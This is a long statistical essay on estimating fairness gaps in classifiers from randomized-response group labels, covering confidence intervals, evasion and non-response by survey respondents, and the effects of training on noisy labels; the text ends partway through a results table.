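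Both methods are approximations that work well in large samples. Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive intervals that are valid for any sample size. For the share of people with a yes-or-no attribute, the 95% interval is the corrected share plus or minus

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n(2p − 1)²))

For 10,000 applicants and p = 0.75, the exact interval is ±2.7 percentage points, compared with ±1.8 from the usual approximation. The exact interval is wider because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no report could have. It is 1/(2p − 1) times as wide as the corresponding interval for true labels, or twice as wide here.

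They also derive intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. An auditor who checks an ordinary interval every week, and stops when it looks alarming, will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. An interval tuned for 10,000 people would make continuous checking safe, but its margin would be ±3.0 points instead of ±2.7.

Extending the exact approach to a gap produces a wide interval. Waudby-Smith and colleagues do so for experiments that compare two treatments, where each person sends a single randomized bit that combines the treatment with the outcome. Their method needs the probability of each treatment, which corresponds here to a known group share. With a 10% minority, the margin for the share is multiplied by 1/0.1 + 1/0.9 = 11.1, so an interval for the gap from 10,000 applicants would be ±0.30, about three times as wide as the approximate one. An auditor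 with this sample has little reason to accept the wider interval, but the approximations become unreliable when the estimated size of the minority is only a few standard errors above zero.

### Impossible rates

A corrected acceptance rate can be negative or above 1, just as a corrected group share can. Suppose that an audit of 500 applicants finds the following:

| | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
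| Report 1 | 145 | 55 |
| Report 0 | 355 | 185 |
| Minority, corrected | 40 | −10 |
| Rest, corrected | 460 | 250 |

The minority's estimated acceptance rate is −0.25, and the estimated gap is −0.79. With the true rates of the running example, about one in seven audits of this size would produce a negative estimate of the number of accepted minority applicants. With 10,000 applicants, this practically never happens.

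As with a group share, the auditor can clip a negative rate to 0 when reporting it. Mozannar and colleagues note that an adjustment is unnecessary if only the difference matters. Their own adjustment moves the groups' rates to the nearest set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is questionable because acceptance rates for different groups need not add up to 1. Among the qualified applicants in the running example, it would change valid rates of 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.40 and 0.60. Clipping each rate separately to the range 0 to 1 avoids this.

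### When the group share is known

An auditor may know the minority's share of applicants, and so the size of each group, from a census or an earlier survey. Dividing the corrected number of accepted applicants in each group by the group's known size, rather than its estimated size, raises the standard error of the gap from 0.053 to 0.069. When chance flips too many majority labels to 1, it inflates both the estimated size of the minority and the estimated number of its members whom the classifier accepted. Dividing one estimate by the other cancels part of this error, and using the known size removes that benefit.

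A better method is to calculate the shrinkage factor from the known share and divide the naive gap by it. In the example, this gives −0.043/0.214 = −0.20, with a standard error of 0.051. This standard error is only slightly smaller than 0.053 because most of the uncertainty is about which applicants the classifier accepted from each group, not how large the groups are.

The known share also has to be the minority's share of the group in which the disparity is measured. If the minority makes up 12% of the local population in a census but 10% of applicants, using the census figure gives a shrinkage factor of 0.247 and an estimated gap of −0.17. A larger sample would not correct this error. For equal opportunity, the auditor would need the minority's share of qualified applicants, which censuses do not record.

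Juarez and Korolova assume that the group sizes are known. They report that when the groups are equally large, errors of up to 50% in these sizes make no significant difference to their error measure. This seems too reassuring, because their estimator divides a total by the group's size. Overstating the size by 50% therefore reduces the group's estimated average performance by a third, however many people take part.

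### Testing for a gap and measuring its size

An auditor who only wants to know whether a gap exists does not need the correction. If the true groups have equal acceptance rates, the reported groups do too, apart from sampling error, so a standard test on the reported labels at the 5% level still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. In the running example, the naive gap of −0.043 is 3.9 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a disparity.

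The noise makes real gaps harder to detect. Suppose the classifier accepts 45% of the minority and 50% of everyone else. With 10,000 applicants, the test would detect this gap 85% of the time using true labels but only 17% of the time using reported labels. Finding no significant disparity in the reported labels would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 81,000 applicants with reported labels, compared with about 8,600 with true labels.

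Correcting the estimate does not make the test more powerful. The corrected gap is the naive gap divided by an estimate of the shrinkage factor, and the standard error grows by about the same proportion. In the running example, the corrected gap is 3.8 standard errors from zero. When the two true rates are nearly equal, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + v/(π(1 − π))

which is 9.3 in the example. This is the same factor as for estimating the minority's share.

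The auditor does need the correction to measure the size of the gap, or to test any hypothesis other than a gap of zero. For example, the four-fifths rule requires the minority's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. To test this, the auditor can estimate r₁ − 0.8r₀, which is negative if the classifier fails the rule. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.052, so the 95% interval runs from −0.20 to just above zero. The reported labels from 10,000 applicants are thus enough to establish that a disparity exists, but not quite enough to establish that it violates the four-fifths rule, even though the true ratio is only 0.60.

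### A bound that holds for any data

Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee for the corrected estimate of equalized odds. According to their Lemma 1, once the sample exceeds a minimum size, every estimated gap is within

√(ln(16/δ)/(2n)) × 4C²/(min P)²

of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. The gaps here are absolute values, and min P is the share of the pool in the smallest combination of outcome and group. In the running example, it is 0.04, for qualified minority applicants. C measures the effect of the device. For two groups it is e^ε/(e^ε − 1), which is 1.5 at ε = ln 3. This is also the corrected label of a person who reports 1, so C is the largest weight that the correction gives to anyone.

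With 10,000 applicants and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 95. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound provides no information about this audit. It would fall to 1 with about 91 million applicants and to 0.1 with about 9 billion. Under the large-sample formula, 95% of audits with 10,000 applicants would have errors below about 0.15.

Lemma 1 shows that the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows, with an error that falls at least as fast as 1/√n. The bound doesn't predict the size of the error, because it has to cover the least favorable data that its assumptions allow, and its proof may add slack at each step. It also grows faster than the error when conditions worsen. Halving a small ε or a small minority's share roughly quadruples the bound but only doubles the standard error. Even with no noise (C = 1), the bound would be about 42 in the example. An organization that used it to plan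 an audit would probably conclude that private audits are impossible.

The proof also appears to be incomplete, because it treats the group shares estimated from the reports as exact. Elsewhere in the appendix, a simpler argument bounds the error in the naive gaps at 0.13 for the running example. Dividing this by the shrinkage factor for qualified applicants, 0.18, bounds the error in the corrected gaps at 0.74 for an auditor who knows the group shares. This bound is more than a hundred times smaller than the proof's, but still too large to be useful.

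### More than two groups

Many audits compare several ethnic groups. The usual extension of Warner's design is k-ary randomized response, which keeps the true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise reports one of the other k − 1 groups at random. Osoba and colleagues apply it to six categories of self-reported race and ethnicity among LinkedIn members. With six groups, the method keeps 94.7% of labels at ε = 4.5 but only 37.5% at ε = ln 3, where it reports each wrong group 12.5% of the time.

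The correction works as before, but each person has a separate corrected label for each group. Let P be the probability of reporting the true group and q the probability of reporting a particular wrong one. A person's corrected label for a group is (1 − q)/(P − q) if they report that group and −q/(P − q) if they report another. At ε = ln 3 with six groups, these values are 3.5 and −0.5. Each person's six corrected labels add up to 3.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 1.

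*Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) describes an equivalent design in which people answer truthfully with some probability and otherwise pick a category at random, possibly their own. For six groups at ε = ln 3, the probability of a truthful answer is 0.25. The auditor subtracts the 12.5% that random picks contribute to each group's reported share and divides the rest by 0.25.

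More groups make each estimate less precise at the same ε. Suppose the 10% minority in the running example is one of six groups, and the classifier accepts 50% of each of the others. The standard error of the minority's acceptance rate rises from 0.048 with a yes-or-no question to 0.075 with six categories, so the auditor needs about 2.4 times as many people for the same precision. An auditor concerned about one group can avoid this loss of precision by asking only whether people belong to it, but then learns nothing about differences among the remaining groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), which uses the two-coin design to estimate the size of a protected group, suggests such a simplification, with "black" and "non-black" as its example.

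An auditor may also want to compare an intersection of groups, such as disabled minority applicants, with everyone else. If each attribute is randomized separately, the auditor can multiply the corrected labels, as *A Simple Algorithm for Estimating Distribution Parameters from n-Dimensional Randomized Binary Responses* shows. At p = 0.75, someone who reports 1 for both attributes counts as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 disabled minority applicants, someone who reports 1 for only one of them as −0.75, and someone who reports 0 for both as 0.25. The algorithm takes only a few lines of code, but the number of people needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If all the combined groups are equally large, estimating their shares from randomized labels takes 4 times as many people as using true labels for one attribute, 8 times as many for two and about 18 times as many for three.

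Those figures also understate how many people the auditor needs, since each additional report weakens privacy. To keep the total ε for two attributes at ln 3, each attribute must get half of it, and the auditor then needs about 74 times as many people as with true labels. If people instead report the two attributes together, as one attribute with k = 4, the auditor needs only 9 times as many at the same total ε. This also gives better estimates for each attribute alone, because the reported combination has the right value for a given attribute two-thirds of the time, compared with 63% if people report the two attributes separately.

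However, intersecting groups are often very small. If 10% of 10,000 applicants belong to the minority and 10% of those are disabled, only 100 applicants are in both groups. Even with the four-way design at ε = ln 3, the estimate of this number has a standard error of about 113, so the auditor could not tell from the reports whether the group has any members, let alone whether the classifier treats them fairly.

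## What happens when people do not follow the procedure

The correction assumes that each report equals the true label with probability p. People can break this assumption in two ways. Someone who tosses coins in private can say "no" whatever the coins show, which this section calls evasion. If a phone does the randomizing, the person cannot override it but can enter a false answer, which the phone then randomizes correctly. Survey researchers have mostly studied people who do the randomizing themselves.

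### Do people answer honestly?

The most direct test is to question people whose true answers the researchers already know. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found only six such studies from 35 years of research. All six measured how often people denied something that was true of them. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by telephone, 47% on written questionnaires and 62% on a computer. The telephone, questionnaire and computer figures each come from a single study. Error rates for randomized response ranged from 11% to 54%, and in two of the five studies that also used face-to-face interviews, the interviews produced fewer wrong answers.

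The same meta-analysis covers 32 studies that compared methods without knowing the true answers. The researchers assumed that people under-report embarrassing things, so they treated higher estimates as better. By this standard, randomized response usually did better than the other methods, and its advantage was larger on more sensitive topics. An auditor might therefore gain a lot by using it to ask about religion where a religious minority is in danger, and very little by using it to ask about age. But the results varied widely between studies, and neither the type of device nor the probability of getting the sensitive question explained the variation.

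An election gave researchers a rare chance to compare survey estimates with the actual vote. In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had found only 44% opposed. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where 65.3% of votes were against the amendment, and reported the results in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*. When asked directly, 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", or 40% of those who said how they had voted.

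The researchers asked 943 of these people to toss a coin and say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". About 31.5% of those who answered said "no". Only people who got tails, about half the respondents, should have been able to answer "no", so doubling this figure gives an estimate that 63% voted "no", close to the real result. The weighted estimates for each county had an average error of 4 percentage points, compared with 24 for the direct question.

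Some respondents did not follow the instructions. In a practice round, the interviewers used the coin method to ask whether people had voted. Everyone had, so every answer should have been "yes", but about 8% said "no". When the interviewers then asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads. If 65% had also tossed or claimed heads on the real question, the same answers would imply that 90% voted against the amendment. Rosenfeld and colleagues made a different assumption about people who did not toss the coin and got 54.9%. The accuracy of the 63% estimate may therefore be partly luck, although 54.9% is still better than the estimate from the direct question.

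The Mississippi design also never forced anyone to give the embarrassing answer, because that answer was having voted "no" and the coin could only force a "yes". In most surveys, the device sometimes requires an innocent person to give the embarrassing answer. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found in nine experiments that people worry others will take this answer as an admission. Randomized response often produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some were negative. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. Most fairness audits would face this problem, because the device would require some majority applicants to report minority membership.

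Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested guilty and innocent people separately. They recruited 6,505 people online to play one of two dice games with a $2 prize, then asked whether they had cheated. In one game, players won if they had privately predicted the roll, so nobody could catch a cheat. Because one honest player in six should win, the researchers could still estimate that about 25% cheated. In the other game, where players won by rolling a six and the software recorded the rolls, about 5% cheated.

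When asked directly, about 10% of cheaters in the prediction game confessed. A forced-response design did no better, and an unrelated-question design raised the figure only to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who had not cheated, the forced-response design gave negative estimates of the cheating rate, which Höglinger and Jann attribute to people who said "no" when the device required a "yes".

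They also tested the crosswise model, which pairs a sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. Respondents report only whether their two answers are the same or different. The probabilities are the same as with Warner's spinner, but neither answer looks like a confession. Almost 30% of cheaters in the prediction game admitted cheating this way. But the method also wrongly classified 10.7% of honest players in that game as cheaters, and 11.9% in the other game.

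The crosswise model estimated that about 15% of people had cheated in the prediction game, which was closer to the true 25% than any other method's estimate. But more than half of that 15% were honest players. The model counted 10.7% of the honest 75% as cheaters, which added 8 percentage points to the estimate, and 28% of the 25% who cheated, which added only 7. A researcher who knew only the totals would have judged the crosswise model the most accurate method, although it classified the fewest individuals correctly.

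Researchers still disagree about how much of the crosswise model's apparent success comes from such errors. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) describe a study designed to separate honest admissions from random answers, and present it as evidence that the model works. In *Unraveling honest responding*, Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments published from 2017 to 2021 on making survey answers more honest. Of the 12 papers they list on randomized response and related designs, eight found a significant improvement. Seven of those eight used designs that, like the crosswise model, need no coin or die. Zaal and colleagues warn that a higher estimate does not prove that people answered more honestly.

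How a survey is carried out may matter as much as the choice of method. In *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (2010), Holbrook and Krosnick found that people in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the telephone survey failed because it had no practice round and made respondents keep two questions in mind at once.

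### How evasion changes the estimates

Suppose the applicants in the running example toss two coins in private, and some of the minority always say "no". The correction counts each person who reports 0 as −0.5 minority applicants. A minority applicant who follows the procedure counts as 1 on average, so each evader lowers the estimated size of the minority by 1.5 people. If a share c of the minority evades, the estimated group share is

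π̂ = π × (1 − cp/(2p − 1))

on average. With p = 0.75, evasion by 10% of the minority lowers the estimate by 15%, from 1,000 people to 850. The same evasion would lower it by 11% at p = 0.9 and by 30% at p = 0.6. A noisier device may persuade more people to be honest, but each person who still evades does more damage.

The effect of evasion on the measured gap depends on who evades. The table shows the corrected estimates an auditor would get on average. Evasion is unrelated to the classifier's decision in every row except the third.

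| Who always says "no" | Estimated minority share | Minority's acceptance rate | Everyone else's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0% | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 10% of the minority | 8.5% | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 20% of rejected minority applicants | 7.9% | 0.38 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| 10% of the majority | 5.5% | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| 10% of everyone | 4.0% | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.42 |

If minority applicants evade at the same rate whether or not the classifier accepted them, the estimated number of minority applicants and the estimated number accepted both fall by 15%, so their estimated acceptance rate is still 0.30. The estimated acceptance rate for everyone else falls very slightly, because the correction counts the evaders in that group.

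Evasion by rejected minority applicants makes the gap in acceptance rates look smaller than it is. If 140 of the 700 rejected minority applicants evade, the estimated size of the minority falls from 1,000 to 790 while the number accepted remains 300, so the estimated acceptance rate rises from 30% to about 38%. Rejected applicants may have more reason to distrust the organization if they learn the decision before they answer. An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting the reports before anyone learns the decision.

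When majority applicants evade, the classifier instead looks much more biased than it is. John and colleagues found that these people worry about a misleading "yes". A majority applicant who follows the procedure counts as 0 minority applicants on average, and one who always says "no" counts as −0.5. Each majority evader therefore changes the estimate by a third as much as a minority evader, but there are nine times as many majority applicants. If 900 of them evade, the estimated number of minority applicants falls by 450. Half of the 900 were accepted, so the estimated number of accepted minority applicants falls by 225, from 300 to 75.

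If a sixth of all applicants always said "no", the estimated size of the minority would be zero, and with more evasion it would be negative. A clearly negative estimate in a large sample is therefore a sign of evasion rather than chance.

### Random answers

Other people answer at random because they are confused or not paying attention. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2% and 19% of respondents to crosswise questions admitted this in surveys that asked about it directly. It also shows that if a share g of respondents answer at random, the estimated group share moves from the true share π toward 50% by g(0.5 − π) on average. The 10.7% of honest dice players who appeared to have cheated is consistent with about a fifth of all the honest players answering at random.

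If 10% of the applicants in the running example answered at random, the estimated minority share would be 14% instead of 10%. The extra people counted as minority would mostly be majority applicants, so the minority's estimated acceptance rate would rise to 0.36 and the gap would shrink to −0.13.

Random answers raise the estimated share and evasion lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out in the share but not in the gap. If 15% of all applicants answer at random and 10% always say "no", the auditor will get the correct minority share of 10% but a gap of −0.15. Checking the estimated share against a census would not reveal the error in the gap.

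### When software does the randomizing

Randomizing on the person's own phone prevents people from evading the randomizing device or making mistakes with it. Nobody has to say anything untrue, because majority applicants enter their real group and the phone flips a quarter of their labels. This removes the cause of the largest errors in the table.

People can still enter a false answer. A minority applicant who enters "majority" counts as 0 on average instead of −0.5, so if 10% of the minority do this, the estimated minority share falls by 10%, whatever the value of p, rather than by 15%. If 20% of rejected minority applicants do it, the minority's estimated acceptance rate is 0.35 and the estimated gap is −0.14. This is closer to the true gap than the −0.11 that evasion would produce, but still understates it by more than a quarter.

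Accidental errors also matter when the minority is small. If 2% of majority applicants tap the wrong option, 180 of them are counted with the 1,000 minority applicants, and the measured gap shrinks to −0.17.

False entries are harder to detect than evasion because, without outside information, the auditor cannot distinguish the resulting reports from those of a pool with fewer minority applicants. People must also trust the software. Someone who tosses a coin can see that the result is random, but most people cannot check what an app does with their answer. The survey results above come from devices whose outcomes respondents kept to themselves, so they may be a poor guide to how honestly people would answer an app.

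### Detecting and correcting evasion

Survey researchers can estimate evasion by giving randomly chosen halves of the sample devices with different retention probabilities. Let a be the share of all applicants who belong to the minority and follow the procedure, and b the share who belong to the majority and follow it. Everyone else always says "no". The expected share of "yes" answers in each half is

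λ = pa + (1 − p)b

Two values of p give two equations, which the auditor can solve for a and b. Suppose that 10% of all applicants evade, and that p is 0.75 for half of the applicants and 0.9 for the other half. The expected shares of "yes" are 27.0% and 16.2%, which give a = 0.09 and b = 0.81, leaving 10% who evade. With 5,000 applicants in each half, the standard error of the estimated share who evade is 3.8 percentage points. The half with p = 0.9 also has less privacy, with an ε of about 2.2 instead of 1.1. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, a meta-analysis, includes six studies that used forced response with this kind of cheating detection and three that used forced response without it.

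The auditor can solve the same equations for accepted applicants only, to estimate acceptance rates among people who follow the procedure. If evasion is unrelated to the decision, the estimated gap is on average the true gap of −0.20. If 20% of rejected minority applicants evade, the estimated gap is −0.15, because the method cannot determine which group the evaders belong to. The method does not detect false entries into software, because they lower the estimated share equally at every value of p.

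A control question can reveal random answers. Sayed and colleagues gave elite athletes a crosswise question to which the researchers knew each person's correct answer. Half of those who answer at random will get it right by chance, so doubling the share of wrong answers estimates the share of people who answered at random. This simple method failed because the question asked whether the athletes held a license. Sports associations often arrange the license, so some athletes did not know they had one. The researchers had to use a more complicated calculation. An audit could instead ask whether people had applied for the job.

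In four surveys, correcting for random answers and for people who always chose the safer-looking option lowered the estimated rate of doping by 18% to 41%. The largest change was from 16.6% to 9.8%. Nobody knows the true rates, so Sayed and colleagues call for tests in which the truth is known.

If an auditor estimates that a share g of applicants answer at random, replacing p with (1 − g)p + g/2 corrects both the group share and the gap. This assumes that random answering is equally common in both groups and among accepted and rejected applicants. The assumption may not hold when employers select on education, as they often do. In the Mississippi survey, 67% of people without a college degree reported heads on the practice toss, compared with 61% of graduates, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

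An auditor who knows the minority's true share of the pool can compare it with the estimated share. An estimate of 4% when the true share is 10% shows that something has gone wrong. The auditor can also use the known share to calculate the shrinkage factor, then divide the naive gap by that factor. When 10% of everyone evades, this gives a gap of −0.19, compared with −0.42 from the usual correction. When only rejected minority applicants evade, this method gives −0.09 and does not help.

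Without any of this information, the auditor can still work out how much evasion would change the conclusion. Suppose the corrected estimates are those in the third row of the table, with a gap of −0.11. If 10% of rejected minority applicants had evaded, the true gap would be −0.15, and if 30% had, it would be −0.26. If the evaders were instead 5% of the majority, among both accepted and rejected applicants, the true gap would be −0.08. Publishing this range would be more honest than publishing −0.11 with a confidence interval, because the interval covers only sampling error and the device's noise.

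### People who do not answer at all

Randomized response does not correct for people who refuse to answer. In the earlier example of direct questions, 60% of accepted minority applicants and 40% of rejected ones answered, and the measured gap was −0.11 instead of −0.20. If the same people answer through a randomizer, the corrected gap is also −0.11 on average, but its standard error is larger.

A randomizer helps only if it leads more people to answer. In Mississippi, 13% of respondents did not answer the randomized question, compared with 19% for the direct one. But only 5.3% of the people the researchers tried to survey took part, and the choice of question could do little to raise that share. If a randomizer raised the response rate among rejected minority applicants from 40% to 50% and changed nothing else, the gap in the example would be −0.16.

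The auditor knows the classifier's decision for everyone, including people who did not answer, and can weight the responses so that accepted and rejected applicants appear in the right proportions. This works if whether people answer depends only on the decision. It barely helps in the example, where half of the majority answer regardless of the decision. The overall response rates are 51% for accepted applicants and 49% for rejected ones, so the auditor sees almost no sign of the 20-point difference in response rates within the minority.

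Even a small amount of non-response leaves a wide range of possible gaps. Suppose that 95% of 10,000 applicants answer, and that the corrected gap among them is −0.20. Of the 500 who do not answer, the classifier accepted 240 and rejected 260. If all the accepted ones belong to the minority and all the rejected ones to the majority, the true gap is −0.04. If the reverse is true, the gap is −0.28. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the reports.

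Narrowing the range requires information about the people who are hard to reach. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses records of repeated attempts to contact people. Another approach is to vary the invitation at random, for example by sending only some people a postcard in advance, and see how the answers change as more people respond. This works only if the variations substantially change the response rate. In the turnout survey, the postcard and three other variations had too little effect to be useful.

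## Training on reported group labels and testing on true ones

Training a classifier on reported group labels can change whom it accepts. The shrinkage factor describes only measurement error, so it cannot predict how this training affects the gap.

Makhlouf, Arcolezi and two colleagues analyzed this effect in the two-classifier comparison described earlier. Both classifiers use the group label and other features, X, as inputs. The researchers randomize only the group labels in one classifier's training data, and both classifiers receive true group labels when they make predictions about new people.

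In most of their datasets, A = 1 is the favored group, such as men or non-black defendants, but in the running example it is the minority. This section follows their convention, so a positive gap means that group 0 is worse off.

The set-up assumes that an organization has only reported labels for the people in its training data but knows the true label of everyone it later judges. Mozannar and colleagues instead assume that both sets of people send reported labels. The choice affects acceptance rates. Suppose a classifier accepts people labeled group 1 and rejects otherwise identical people labeled group 0. If applicants also sent reported labels with p = 0.75, it would accept 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. The gap would halve because some applicants would be judged by the wrong label.

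### How noise changes a majority decision

Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume that a classifier follows the majority. For each combination of features and group, it accepts everyone if at least half of such people in the training data had a positive outcome, and otherwise rejects everyone. Take the people who share one set of features x, and define a margin for each group:

Δₐ = P(Y = 1, X = x, A = a) − P(Y = 0, X = x, A = a)

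The classifier accepts group a if Δₐ is zero or more. With reported labels, it uses the margin among people who report a. This group contains a share p of the people who truly belong to a and a share 1 − p of the others, so its expected margin is

Δ′₁ = pΔ₁ + (1 − p)Δ₀ and Δ′₀ = pΔ₀ + (1 − p)Δ₁

Suppose Δ₁ = 0.05 and Δ₀ = −0.10. The table gives counts that fit these margins in a training set of 10,000 people, of whom 3,300 share the features x.

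| | Qualified | Unqualified | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group 1 | 900 | 400 | +500 | Accept |
| True group 0 | 500 | 1,500 | −1,000 | Reject |
| Report 1, p = 0.75 | 800 | 675 | +125 | Accept |
| Report 0, p = 0.75 | 600 | 1,225 | −625 | Reject |
| Report 1, p = 0.60 | 740 | 840 | −100 | Reject |
| Report 0, p = 0.60 | 660 | 1,060 | −400 | Reject |

At p = 0.75, the classifier makes the same decisions as before. At p = 0.60, enough unqualified members of group 0 report 1 to outweigh the qualified majority in group 1, and the classifier rejects both groups. This happens when 0.05p < 0.10(1 − p), or equivalently when p/(1 − p) < 2, which corresponds to ε < ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

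The gap among these people falls from 1 to 0 because the classifier now rejects 1,300 members of group 1, including 900 who are qualified. Nobody in group 0 is better off, so this is what philosophers and economists call leveling down.

With Δ₁ = 0.10 and Δ₀ = −0.05, the same amount of noise has the opposite effect. If group 0 consists of 400 qualified and 900 unqualified people, its margin is −500 and group 1's is +1,000. At p = 0.60, the margin among people who report 0 is 0.6 × (−500) + 0.4 × 1,000 = +100, so the classifier now accepts all 1,300 members of group 0. This is leveling up, and it also lowers accuracy, because the classifier is now wrong about the 900 unqualified members of group 0 instead of the 400 qualified ones.

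If the two margins have opposite signs, the gap closes when e^ε is less than the ratio of the larger absolute margin to the smaller. Both groups then get the decision that a classifier without group labels would make, which depends on the sum of the two margins. If the margins are equal and opposite, the gap remains at any ε above zero.

Randomizing the group labels in the training data therefore moves the classifier from using the label toward ignoring it, one set of features at a time. Makhlouf and Arcolezi point out that setting ε = 0 is equivalent to deleting the label. A developer who wants only this effect on decisions could delete the label instead and would not have to ask anyone about their group.

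The effect also depends on the developer treating reported labels as true. At p = 0.60, a corrected label is 3 for a report of 1 and −2 for a report of 0. Weighting the reported margins by these values gives 3 × (−100) − 2 × (−400) = +500, the true margin for group 1. A developer who corrected the noise before training would, on average, restore both the original decisions and the original gap.

### The four theorems

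Makhlouf and Arcolezi derive four results from the majority-vote assumption. All four compare the classifiers' decisions about the true groups.

| Metric | Further assumption | Effect of noise on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical disparity | None | Shrinks to zero or stays the same |
| Statistical disparity, features unrelated to group | Uniform discrimination | Moves toward zero or stays the same |
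| Statistical disparity, features related to group | Uniform discrimination | Moves in favor of the disadvantaged group or stays the same, and can pass zero |
| Equal opportunity difference | Reliable outcomes | Moves toward zero or stays the same |

The result for conditional disparity follows from the formula for the margins. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ′₁ − Δ′₀ = (2p − 1)(Δ₁ − Δ₀)

so whichever group had the larger margin still has it. If the original classifier accepted group 1 and rejected group 0, the new one cannot do the reverse. If the original treated both groups alike, their margins were both negative or both non-negative, and adding noise does not change that.

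This holds for expected counts, but it can fail by chance in a small sample. Suppose only two people in the training data share a particular combination of features, a qualified member of group 1 and an unqualified member of group 0. At p = 0.75, the device flips both group labels one time in 16, and the classifier then learns to favor group 0. Datasets with many features contain many such small sets of people.

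Statistical disparity combines the gaps for all feature values. Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume uniform discrimination, meaning that if one group has a higher share of positive outcomes than the other for some feature value, it does not have a lower share for any other value. They consider this natural. For example, a parole system that is harsher on an ethnic group for minor crimes is unlikely to be more lenient toward it for major ones.

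If the features are also unrelated to group membership, the overall gap is a weighted average of the conditional gaps, with the same weights for both groups. Noise sets some of those gaps to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Since no two of these gaps have opposite signs, the average can only move toward zero.

Their synthetic dataset S1 shows this in its simplest form. Half of each group has X = 0 and half has X = 1. Everyone is qualified except people in group 0 with X = 0. A majority-vote classifier trained on true group labels is always right and has a gap of 0.50. When it is trained on reported labels with ε below about 0.85, it accepts everyone, so the gap disappears. Its accuracy falls to 85%, because 15% of the people are unqualified.

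### How proxies can reverse the gap

When features are related to group membership, treating people with the same features alike can still produce a gap between the groups. Noise can then remove one gap and expose another in the opposite direction. The synthetic dataset S5 is an extreme example. These are its frequencies for 10,000 people, with 5,000 in each group:

| | Group 1: positive / negative | Group 0: positive / negative | Trained on true labels | Trained with strong noise |
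|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 300 / 2,400 | 0 / 300 | Reject both | Reject both |
| X = 1 | 1,700 / 300 | 1,700 / 2,700 | Accept group 1 only | Accept both |
| X = 2 | 300 / 0 | 300 / 0 | Accept both | Accept both |

When trained on true group labels, a majority-vote classifier accepts 2,300 members of group 1 (46%) and 300 members of group 0 (6%), a gap of 0.40. Among people with X = 1, the margin is +1,400 in group 1 and −1,000 in group 0, so a classifier trained on reported labels with ε below ln 1.4, about 0.34, accepts people with X = 1 in both groups. Group 1's acceptance rate stays at 46%, but group 0's rises to 94% because the classifier now also accepts the 4,400 of group 0's 5,000 members who have X = 1. The gap becomes −0.48.

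Makhlouf and Arcolezi found almost the same result with actual classifiers trained on S5. The gap went from 0.39 in favor of group 1 to 0.46 in favor of group 0.

This reversal requires very strong noise in S5 but not in S3, another of their datasets. The margins in S3 at X = 1 are +1,400 and −300, so a majority-vote classifier changes its decision once ε falls below about 1.5, and the running example's ε of ln 3 (about 1.1) is already low enough. In their experiment, the gap in S3 went from 0.39 to −0.33. Reporting only absolute values would show a modest improvement and hide the change in which group was disadvantaged.

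Adding noise to the group labels does not change a gap that comes entirely from proxies. The classifier in the earlier example used only an applicant's district, so randomizing the group label would leave its gap at −0.20. The gap in synthetic dataset S4 also comes entirely from proxies, and it stayed at 0.26 at every noise level the researchers used.

### A problem with the equal opportunity theorem

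For equal opportunity, Makhlouf and Arcolezi assume that outcomes are reliable, which they define as equal shares of positive outcomes in both groups among people with the same features. Taken literally, this means that the majority outcome is the same in both groups and remains the same among people who report either label. The noise therefore changes neither the decisions nor the gap. The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement.

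The proof appears to use a different condition, that qualified people in the two groups have the same mix of features. The stated assumption does not imply this condition. The paper presents the synthetic dataset S7 as satisfying the assumption, but S7 satisfies only the other condition. Among people with X = 0 in S7, everyone in group 1 is qualified, compared with 36% of those in group 0.

The argument for statistical disparity also applies to equal opportunity under the proof's condition, as long as the classifier does not favor different groups at different feature values. In S7, a majority-vote classifier trained on true labels has an equal opportunity difference of 0.37. Training on noisy labels reduces the difference to 0.19 when ε is below about 0.34, because the classifier starts rejecting members of group 1 with X = 4. The difference falls to zero when ε is below about 0.22, because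 the classifier starts accepting members of group 0 with X = 0.

### Experiments on real data

Makhlouf and Arcolezi also trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They used four real datasets: COMPAS (records of defendants in a Florida county), LSAC (law students followed to the bar exam), Adult (census data on income), and German Credit (loan applications). They trained on 80% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The shares in the table come from the frequencies they published.

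| Dataset and favorable prediction | Group 0, share of dataset | Positive outcomes | Gap in favorable predictions | Main change in the groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
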